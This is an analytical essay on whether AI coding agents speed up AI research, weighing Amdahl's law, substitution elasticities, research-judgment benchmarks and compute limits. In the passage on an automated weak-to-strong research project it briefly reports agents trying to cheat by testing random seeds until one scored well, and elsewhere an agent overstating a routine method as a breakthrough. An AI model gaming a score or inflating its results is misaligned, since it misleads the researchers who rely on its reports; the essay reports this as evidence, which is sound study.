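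Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that fancier experiments would speed up research by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, though they acknowledge this is a guess. The main reason for caution, as with the personal apps, is that people would have written the tests by hand if they had been enormously valuable. The first few of these new jobs may well be worth a lot, because they were almost worth doing before, but the value falls as people move on to things they would never have considered.

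Evidence from ordinary software suggests that a gain in coding can shrink quickly on the way to released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. A blog post on the paper, of the same title, reports that developers using interactive agents produced 741% more lines of code but released only about 20% more software. When they also used autonomous agents, releases were up by about 30%.

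The blog post fits Amdahl's law to these numbers, treating the rise in commits as the speed-up on the part AI can do and the rise in releases as the overall speed-up. For all three kinds of tool, this implies that AI can speed up about 35% of the work, so even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about half. The share is strikingly similar each time, and close to the fraction of the week that many developers say they spend writing code. However, the law requires a rise in speed per hour, and the calculation uses a rise in output instead. Also, under a fixed workload, commits and releases would rise by the same proportion. Commits rose several times as much, so what developers do must have changed, even if they are only splitting their work into smaller pieces or adding features that few people use.

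Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes them strong complements. Their elasticity measures how well AI can replace a person's effort in producing software, while Kwa's σ measures how well more code makes up for less of the other work a researcher does. Their estimate therefore doesn't directly contradict Kwa's conclusion that σ is at least 0.5. Still, it makes it more plausible that a large increase in code can do very little for the final product. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

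It's hard to know how well this carries over to research. A release needs approval, documentation and often a marketing plan, while a researcher can use an experiment's code the moment it works. But somebody still has to understand the result. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a simplified model to argue that the limit comes from the fraction of a task's decisions that are new to the agent, which people have to make themselves. In that model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. If that's roughly right, coding includes some work that agents can't speed up much, and that share would be largest in the most original research.

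The essay's author conceded much of the original dispute in the discussion below the post. Kokotajlo and Lifland had defined their later milestones as AI systems that match the best researchers at essentially everything the job involves, so by definition no slow human activity would remain to hold these systems back. The remaining disagreement is about how long it takes to build such a system. The concession doesn't support large speed-ups from coding alone, because an AI that does only the engineering, however well, leaves people to do the rest of the research.

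### Bottlenecks in research generally

Researchers in many fields already have tools that are vastly better than people at one part of the job. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the example of economics, where a computer can finish a calculation in a minute that would take a person a lifetime by hand. Our understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step in designing drugs, but drug design as a whole has sped up much less.

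To explain this, Jones models R&D progress as depending on the share of research tasks that machines can perform, how well they perform them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. The parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks, and the more negative it is, the more the weakest task holds back the rest. Jones works with a budget of money and Kwa with a week of hours, but both get the same formula for an improvement in a fixed set of tasks, with σ = 1/(1 − θ).

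Whenever θ is below 0, which means σ is below 1, there is a limit to what any improvement in one set of tasks can achieve:

highest possible U = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

In Jones's main example, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending. If those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If only half of them could benefit, because AI doesn't make a telescope or a building more productive, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

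Jones identifies θ = −1 with Amdahl's law because the law also takes a harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate. In the formulas above, however, Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0, while θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. Amdahl's law assumes that researchers finish the same mix of tasks sooner. In Jones's model, they move money from the tasks that have become cheap to the ones that are slowing them down, which raises output further. With a coding share of one half, the ceiling is 2 under Amdahl's law and 4 when σ is 0.5.

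Some evidence supports that value of σ. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field, which puts a typical field at the bottom of the range Kwa considers plausible for AI research. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, not from changes in what machines can do, so they are suggestive at best. But they give a reason to doubt values of σ above 1, at which code could replace almost everything else.

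The paper's most useful result is that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In Jones's example, infinitely capable AI that does a quarter of human researchers' tasks makes progress at most four times as fast. If it does 90% of them, the limit is 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do roughly half of the human tasks, however capable it is. Beyond that point, each additional task it can do greatly reduces how capable it needs to be.

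The same holds for a researcher's week. With s = 0.5, g = 8 and σ = 0.5, the uplift is 2.2. Doubling the coding speed-up to 16 would raise the uplift to 2.6, while keeping the speed-up at 8 and extending it to another fifth of her week would raise the uplift to 3.3. Some of that fifth could come from launching jobs and watching runs, which agents have already begun to do. Most of the remaining work is deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

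## Choosing experiments and interpreting results

In her hypothetical week, the researcher with the gated model spent five of her 50 hours choosing and planning experiments and four interpreting results. How much she achieved in the rest of the week depended on how well she used those nine hours. Similarly, one of Owen's participants said that if you pick an unimportant topic at the start of a project, the work that follows will be unimportant too. As agents take over more of the engineering, the pace of research depends increasingly on whether they can also choose experiments and interpret results.

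Research judgment covers several abilities that don't always go together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and drawing conclusions from the results. A doctoral student may design excellent experiments for a problem her supervisor gave her but not know what to work on next. Similarly, AI systems in 2026 did well on problems that people had set and scored for them, and worse when they had to define more of the problem themselves.

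### Judging an experiment without writing the code

Two of Owen's eight participants doubted that a researcher can delegate the coding and do only the thinking, which the argument from coding relies on. They said that researchers may need to work through the details of an implementation to understand their results and come up with the next hypothesis. If so, an agent that writes all of a researcher's code saves her less time than she used to spend coding, because she still has to study the code.

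A researcher also has to decide whether to believe the result. Another participant imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The participant would not know whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. The researcher with the gate had this problem with her own code, when a wrong starting value made a good idea look bad.

However, many researchers already leave the code to someone else. Owen found that senior advisers often contribute the high-level plan while junior colleagues work out the details. This works well enough that much of academic science depends on it. But an adviser has usually written a lot of similar code, and can question a student who remembers why she wrote each part.

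Jaffe and Sherburn tested the separation directly. In their benchmark, one AI agent (the Researcher) describes experiments in words, and a second (the Coder) writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code. On a scale where 1 is the best human expert's score, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 with the work divided this way and 0.80 when a single agent did everything.

The uncertainty is large enough that either arrangement could have a moderate advantage, and the tasks were small. But the result suggests that a good report can often substitute for the code. A report would help less with a bug like the one in Hugging Face's random seeds, because whoever wrote it wouldn't have known about the bug either.

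### Choosing the next step on a problem someone else has set

Anthropic tested its models on decisions that its researchers had faced. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

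Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so even a model with the same ability as the researchers would win more often than it lost. These figures therefore don't mean that the model had better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

If the model and the researchers were equally good, and the two sets of moments were equally lopsided in opposite directions, a model that won 64% on the first set should win about 36% on the second. The actual figure was well below that, which suggests that the researchers were still ahead. The calculation is rough, partly because Anthropic gives a single approximate figure for its models on the second set.

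The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares different models on the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judge was also a Claude model and might be biased toward suggestions that sound like its own, although it rated the humans' suggestions higher on the second set.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark scores the results of running the chosen experiments, so it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. It has eight tasks, including selecting training data and training small language models. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used the same Coder as the models but had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results.

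The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months.

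Models have become much quicker at reaching a good solution, but their best solutions have improved more slowly. If you ignore how much computing a model used, the quality of its solution relative to the expert's doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and those experts later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The researcher with the gate faced the same issue when her gated model came out slightly ahead. A model that doesn't check for this variation can do well on a short task and still add ineffective changes to the main training run.

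The evidence mostly supports the common claim that AI only recombines known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the solutions AI systems submitted, and it found none with a component new to the literature. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks and counted three as novel. Agents can also misjudge their own originality. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough.

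But Jaffe and Sherburn's experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their solutions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known component. When people have 40 hours of computing to raise a score, they apparently do much the same thing as AI, so low novelty on such tasks isn't good evidence that AI has worse judgment.

### What happens when nobody supplies a score

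*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from April 2026, shows how much agents can do when they have a clear measure of success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

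Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of total agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared what they learned.

However, people had chosen the problem, written the scoring system and given each agent a different direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left out the starting directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by testing random seeds until one happened to score well.

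The gain was hard to reproduce elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough. Someone who saw only the 97% result would have overestimated what Anthropic had gained.

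*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of research without a score. The test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper studied the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other studied how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

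| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They set up and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the team, because before the experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

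The reviewers' main complaints were about judgment. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

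The agents also handled criticism badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when a good researcher might have redesigned the experiments or started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had most of the same problems.

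Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed the study. But the reviewers' criticisms are specific, and even the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance.

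Both this study and Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tested Opus 4.8. It came close to the best human experts when it had a clear score to improve, but failed badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Newer models would probably do better on both, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as a measure of general research judgment.

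### Deciding what to study

Even the shadow evaluations gave the agents a question that experts already thought worth asking. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they would be to pursue. Other agents then tried to carry out every proposal, whatever its rank.

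AI agents proposed 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents' rankings gave little help in choosing among the proposals. An agent's first choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

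*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by models with access to the literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They often named the right topics and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete plans that researchers pursued. The benchmark measures agreement with a research community rather than the quality of an idea, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly. The low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks.

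Agents can also go from a broad research area to a finished paper without human help in choosing the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers produced this way as borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

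AI companies seem to have reached a similar view. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading companies, which found no sign that any had handed control of its research priorities or budget to agents. OpenAI attributes only a small share of agent tokens to planning, which is consistent with this, though plans are short and would use few tokens anyway.

### How far success in mathematics carries over

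In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. These results are strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas. Finding a long proof also takes something like research judgment, because most approaches fail and the system has to decide which to continue with.

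But mathematicians had already chosen the problems, and decades of failed attempts had established that they were worth solving. A proof can also be checked step by step even when it is very hard to find, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and discard the bad ones. An AI experiment, by contrast, uses GPU time and returns a noisy number, and no checker will detect that it addresses a pointless question. OpenAI similarly found GPT-5, an earlier model, especially helpful in mathematics and theoretical computer science because their structure is explicit and feedback is fast.

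Checkable answers also help with training. A company can generate millions of practice problems in mathematics or programming, but can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) points out that there is no answer key for which scientific hypotheses will turn out promising.

Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence of how much a clear score matters. For four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. The models made up their own tests to guide their work, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had worked with the score visible and might also have done worse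 without it.

Success in mathematics probably carries over well to the parts of AI research that most resemble it, such as making a GPU kernel faster or reaching a given loss with less computation. It probably carries over less well to deciding what a new evaluation should measure or whether to abandon a project. More problems can come to resemble mathematics, because people can make a vague problem checkable by designing a good score for it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such scores to become the main bottleneck in AI safety research. Designing a score that agents can't exploit also takes research judgment, so this progress would give people with good judgment more to do.

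### Rare insights or many small steps

Researchers disagree about how much any of this will hold back automation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

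Two thought validation was the difficulty, since AI can easily produce many ideas but struggles to tell the good ones from the bad. Kanke's results a year later fit this rather well. A doctoral student added that a few ideas have a huge impact while most are mediocre, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than exceptional.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers have seen the progress firsthand, but they also joined because they believed in it, and their employers benefit from optimism. The interviews took place before the tests described above, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments people make than of how many people believe each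 one.

Some argue that judgment decides how fast research goes and that coding is secondary. *Does AI speed up research?*, an economics newsletter, argues that the best researchers have far better judgment than average ones, which is one reason doubling the number of researchers doesn't double output. It also argues that judgment matters more as a field uses up its easy discoveries. In *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng ranks four kinds of software work by how much agents speed them up and puts research last. He expects web developers to work dramatically faster than a year earlier, but has raised his expectations of research teams much less.

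The main counterargument comes from Anthropic, which agrees that choosing problems is still a human strength but says that AI rarely advances through "eureka" moments. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says that Claude now excels at this work.

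Research on past progress gives this view partial support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the transformer was worth about as much as having seven times the computing power. All improvements in methods over nine years were worth a factor of about 20,000. Because such gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

ln 7 / ln 20,000 ≈ 0.20

The transformer, the most famous idea in the field, therefore accounts for about a fifth of the progress, or nearly two years' worth. The paper notes that the transformer may also have made it easier to benefit from more computing power, an effect this calculation leaves out.

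A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), provides contrary evidence. It tested many individual innovations and found that most gave small improvements. Together they produced less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 10% of the total gain at the scale of computing used in 2023. The paper emphasizes innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of computing. If a few of these produced most of the gains, finding the right idea matters much more than Anthropic's description suggests. Both studies estimate past progress from incomplete records, and neither establishes how much of the next few years' progress will come from small steps.

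Even if most progress is incremental, engineering doesn't necessarily drive it. Somebody has to decide which of a hundred possible small changes to test, and whether a gain of half a percent is real. These decisions are modest compared with inventing the transformer, but they still require research judgment. Anthropic more or less accepts this when it describes everyday research as a chain of decisions about the next step. Its argument therefore depends on AI becoming good at small decisions as well as at code. The tests suggest that this is happening quickly on problems with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier work consists of such problems.

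Anthropic also argues that AI would speed up research considerably even if it never developed good judgment, because each person could direct much more work. This is plausible up to a point, but the company also reports that its staff now generate far more ideas than it can pursue. When ideas and code are easy to produce, more of the value comes from choosing which ideas to pursue, and a researcher who directs ten projects has less time to think about each one.

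Running more experiments can make up for some poor judgment about which ones to run. Wen and colleagues found that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. People with good judgment would have wrongly skipped those experiments. But even if an agent writes the code for free, GPUs still cost money, and testing every idea may be unaffordable at the scale where results start to matter for a company's main model.

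## Waiting for experiments: computing power as the other input

An experiment needs both code and a machine to run it on. When coding takes less time, researchers have experiments ready sooner. How much this helps depends on how long the experiments run and how many machines are free.

### A day of coding, then an hour or a week of running

Suppose the researcher with the gated model takes eight hours to code an experiment, which then runs for an hour. She gets a result after nine hours. If an agent lets her code eight times as fast, she gets it after two hours, 4.5 times as fast.

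If the experiment instead runs day and night for a week, the wait for a result falls from 176 hours to 169, or about 4%, and even instant coding would save only eight hours.

While one experiment ran, she would code the next. In a five-day week she could start five of these long experiments without the agent and 40 with it, if she had that many worth running. But each one occupies a machine for a week, so she would need 40 machines instead of five. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that renting a GPU costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, 40 machines with eight GPUs each would cost roughly $80,000 to $160,000 a week. One machine could run 40 of the hour-long experiments and still be idle for most of the week.

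More machines help a researcher only if she can run her experiments side by side. If she needs each result to design the next experiment, she has to wait every time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that on their benchmark, extra time lets a researcher learn from one result after another, while extra machines only let her try more things at once. She could finish a run sooner by spreading it over more machines, but on a shared cluster those machines would come from somebody else's experiment.

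### What companies spend on experiments

Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses for research experiments, as opposed to its main training runs or serving customers. Companies rarely publish the amount. Denain and Wu estimated it for three companies by comparing each one's total spending on R&D compute with the likely cost of the final training runs for its released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
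|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went partly to experiments, but also to generating synthetic training data and to models that the companies never released. The figure for MiniMax is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from a rough estimate for a single model. Still, final runs were a small part of the total at all three companies. If OpenAI had canceled all its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about a tenth more compute for everything else.

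More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times OpenAI's 2025 budget. None of these figures separates experiments from final runs.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that demand for this computing power is high. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers had been short of experiments to run, many of those GPUs would have sat idle. The replacement experiments may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced, but OpenAI does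 call compute "another gating factor" for progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Five researchers imagine a company with unlimited labor

In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that AI had taken over all the work. They published the answers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee. The copies have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labor. It has extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate.

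Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck, because experiments were waiting for machines. Their guesses about the overall pace of AI progress mostly fell between 2 and 20 times the normal rate, and they stressed how unsure they were.

The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the copies used compute more efficiently in various ways. The table gives the answers as multiples of normal speed.

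| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than for no bugs | More than for no bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

The answers aren't always consistent. Researcher 5's three gains multiply to about 1.4 times, but the same researcher expected an overall gain of 3 to 10 times. The rest would have to come from better ideas or work that needs little compute, unless the researcher hadn't compared the two answers.

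The researchers said that small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to code them, while large ones are limited by compute. This is the most useful finding for the argument from coding, because it means that coding agents should let researchers run many more small experiments but only slightly more large ones, as in the example of the hour and the week.

Five people from the interviewers' professional networks can't represent the field, and Forethought thinks their views are closest to those of researchers who expect fast progress. The copies in the scenario also do far more than coding agents, since they choose experiments and interpret results. If 900 times as much labor of every kind would make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, agents that do only the engineering would achieve considerably less with the same computing power.

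### How engineering can save computing power

A company with plenty of engineering labor can use some of it to get more out of each GPU. The researchers disagreed about how much this would help, partly because each method has a weakness.

Bugs waste computing power when a team has to repeat a run. Guesses about how fast research would go without bugs range from 5% faster to five times as fast, possibly because people define bugs differently. One interviewee included cases in which a researcher runs an experiment and then realizes that the question was misguided, which better code wouldn't prevent. Teams also usually test at small scale and fix most ordinary coding errors before a large run, so these errors waste less computing power than one might expect from how many there are. Hugging Face's faulty random seeds were an exception. The error was in the software that split the model across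 GPUs, so a test on one GPU couldn't have revealed it.

Agents can also watch every run and stop the hopeless ones. If the researcher could stop half of her week-long experiments after two days, the average run would take 4.5 days, and the same machines could run about 1.6 times as many experiments. But she might stop the wrong ones. A change that slows learning at first can still give a better result by the end, and a run can look healthy when it isn't, as Hugging Face's did.

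Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. One interviewee thought mixed-precision training, which does some of the arithmetic with fewer digits, could double the speed. Small experiments probably have room for improvement, since Denain and Wu note that waiting, failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often in them than in final runs. Large experiments offer less room, and another interviewee said companies had already heavily optimized their GPU use.

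Some of these gains also have a hard limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. If a company uses the savings to train a bigger model, its researchers will also want bigger experiments to match, so they may not be able to run any more experiments near the size of the main model than before.

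Testing ideas on smaller models could save the most computing power. If results from a model a thousandth of the size were fully reliable, researchers could run roughly a thousand tests with the computing power now needed for one. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve much smaller predecessors such as GPT-2. A researcher who had tested it only on GPT-2 might have dropped one of the most important methods in the field.

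It's unclear how common such methods are. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, considers this a key question in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the main evidence that they matter a lot. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize it, methods for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Epoch AI concludes that such innovations pose a compute bottleneck. However, a method that helps more at large scale may still help a little at small scale, and a careful researcher could then spot it by testing several small sizes and looking at the trend.

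Better-designed experiments also need less computing power, though designing them takes research judgment as well as engineering. On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much GPU time as the best human experts. But every experiment ran on a single GPU, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would save as much on the large experiments where computing power is scarcest. The GPU time also excludes the computing power the model used while thinking.

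Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, and it may still be low. But the Forethought scenario assumed free computing power for its digital workers, whereas a real company has to take it from experiments or buy more.

### Estimating how far labor can replace compute

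All of these savings substitute labor for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can make this substitution. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ), as in Kwa's formulas, but between research labor and research compute rather than code and other work.

They inferred it from what companies buy. If labor and compute replace each other easily, a company will switch to compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages. If it needs them in fixed proportions, a change in price will make little difference. The equation is:

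ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

This version estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean labor could easily replace compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

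The two versions give different results because they price different things. The price of a single calculation fell a long way over the decade, while companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Companies do this when compute gets cheaper and can easily replace labor. But models grew so quickly that an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive, even relative to wages. Measured this way, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

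Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. That it did favors the second version, but the second version's data are worse. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Denain and Wu suggests the ratio is far higher. If the true ratio were constant, this error wouldn't matter, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But the ratio may well have changed over ten years, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's estimate could then be badly wrong.

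The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress only if the value is below 1. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 paper calls the findings inconclusive. Another 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

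Cunningham and colleagues suggest some better ways to find out. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labor and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers about a doubling of researchers would give answers too similar to distinguish between values of σ. If labor and compute matter equally, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 41% when it is 1, and no manager can judge output that precisely. The gap is wider with ten times the researchers, when output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 3.2 times in the second, but few managers have seen a team grow that much with no extra machines.

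### How much a fixed supply of compute limits progress

Davidson, one of the interviewers, argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't be a tight limit at first. The argument starts from the ceilings that different values of σ imply when labor and compute have equal weight. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the interviews' 900-fold increase in labor.

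| σ | Fastest possible progress with unlimited labor | Progress with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 17 times |
| 1 | No limit | 30 times |

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling of 2 is lower than the ceiling of 4 for a researcher who codes half the time, because she can move her hours to whatever is slowing her down, while the amount of compute here is fixed.

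Skeptics often cite a σ of about 0.7, which comes from a study of labor and capital in American factories. Davidson thinks a ceiling of 6 is implausibly low for AI research, since factories have no equivalent of testing an idea on a tiny model. The factory estimates also describe hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two. Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1.

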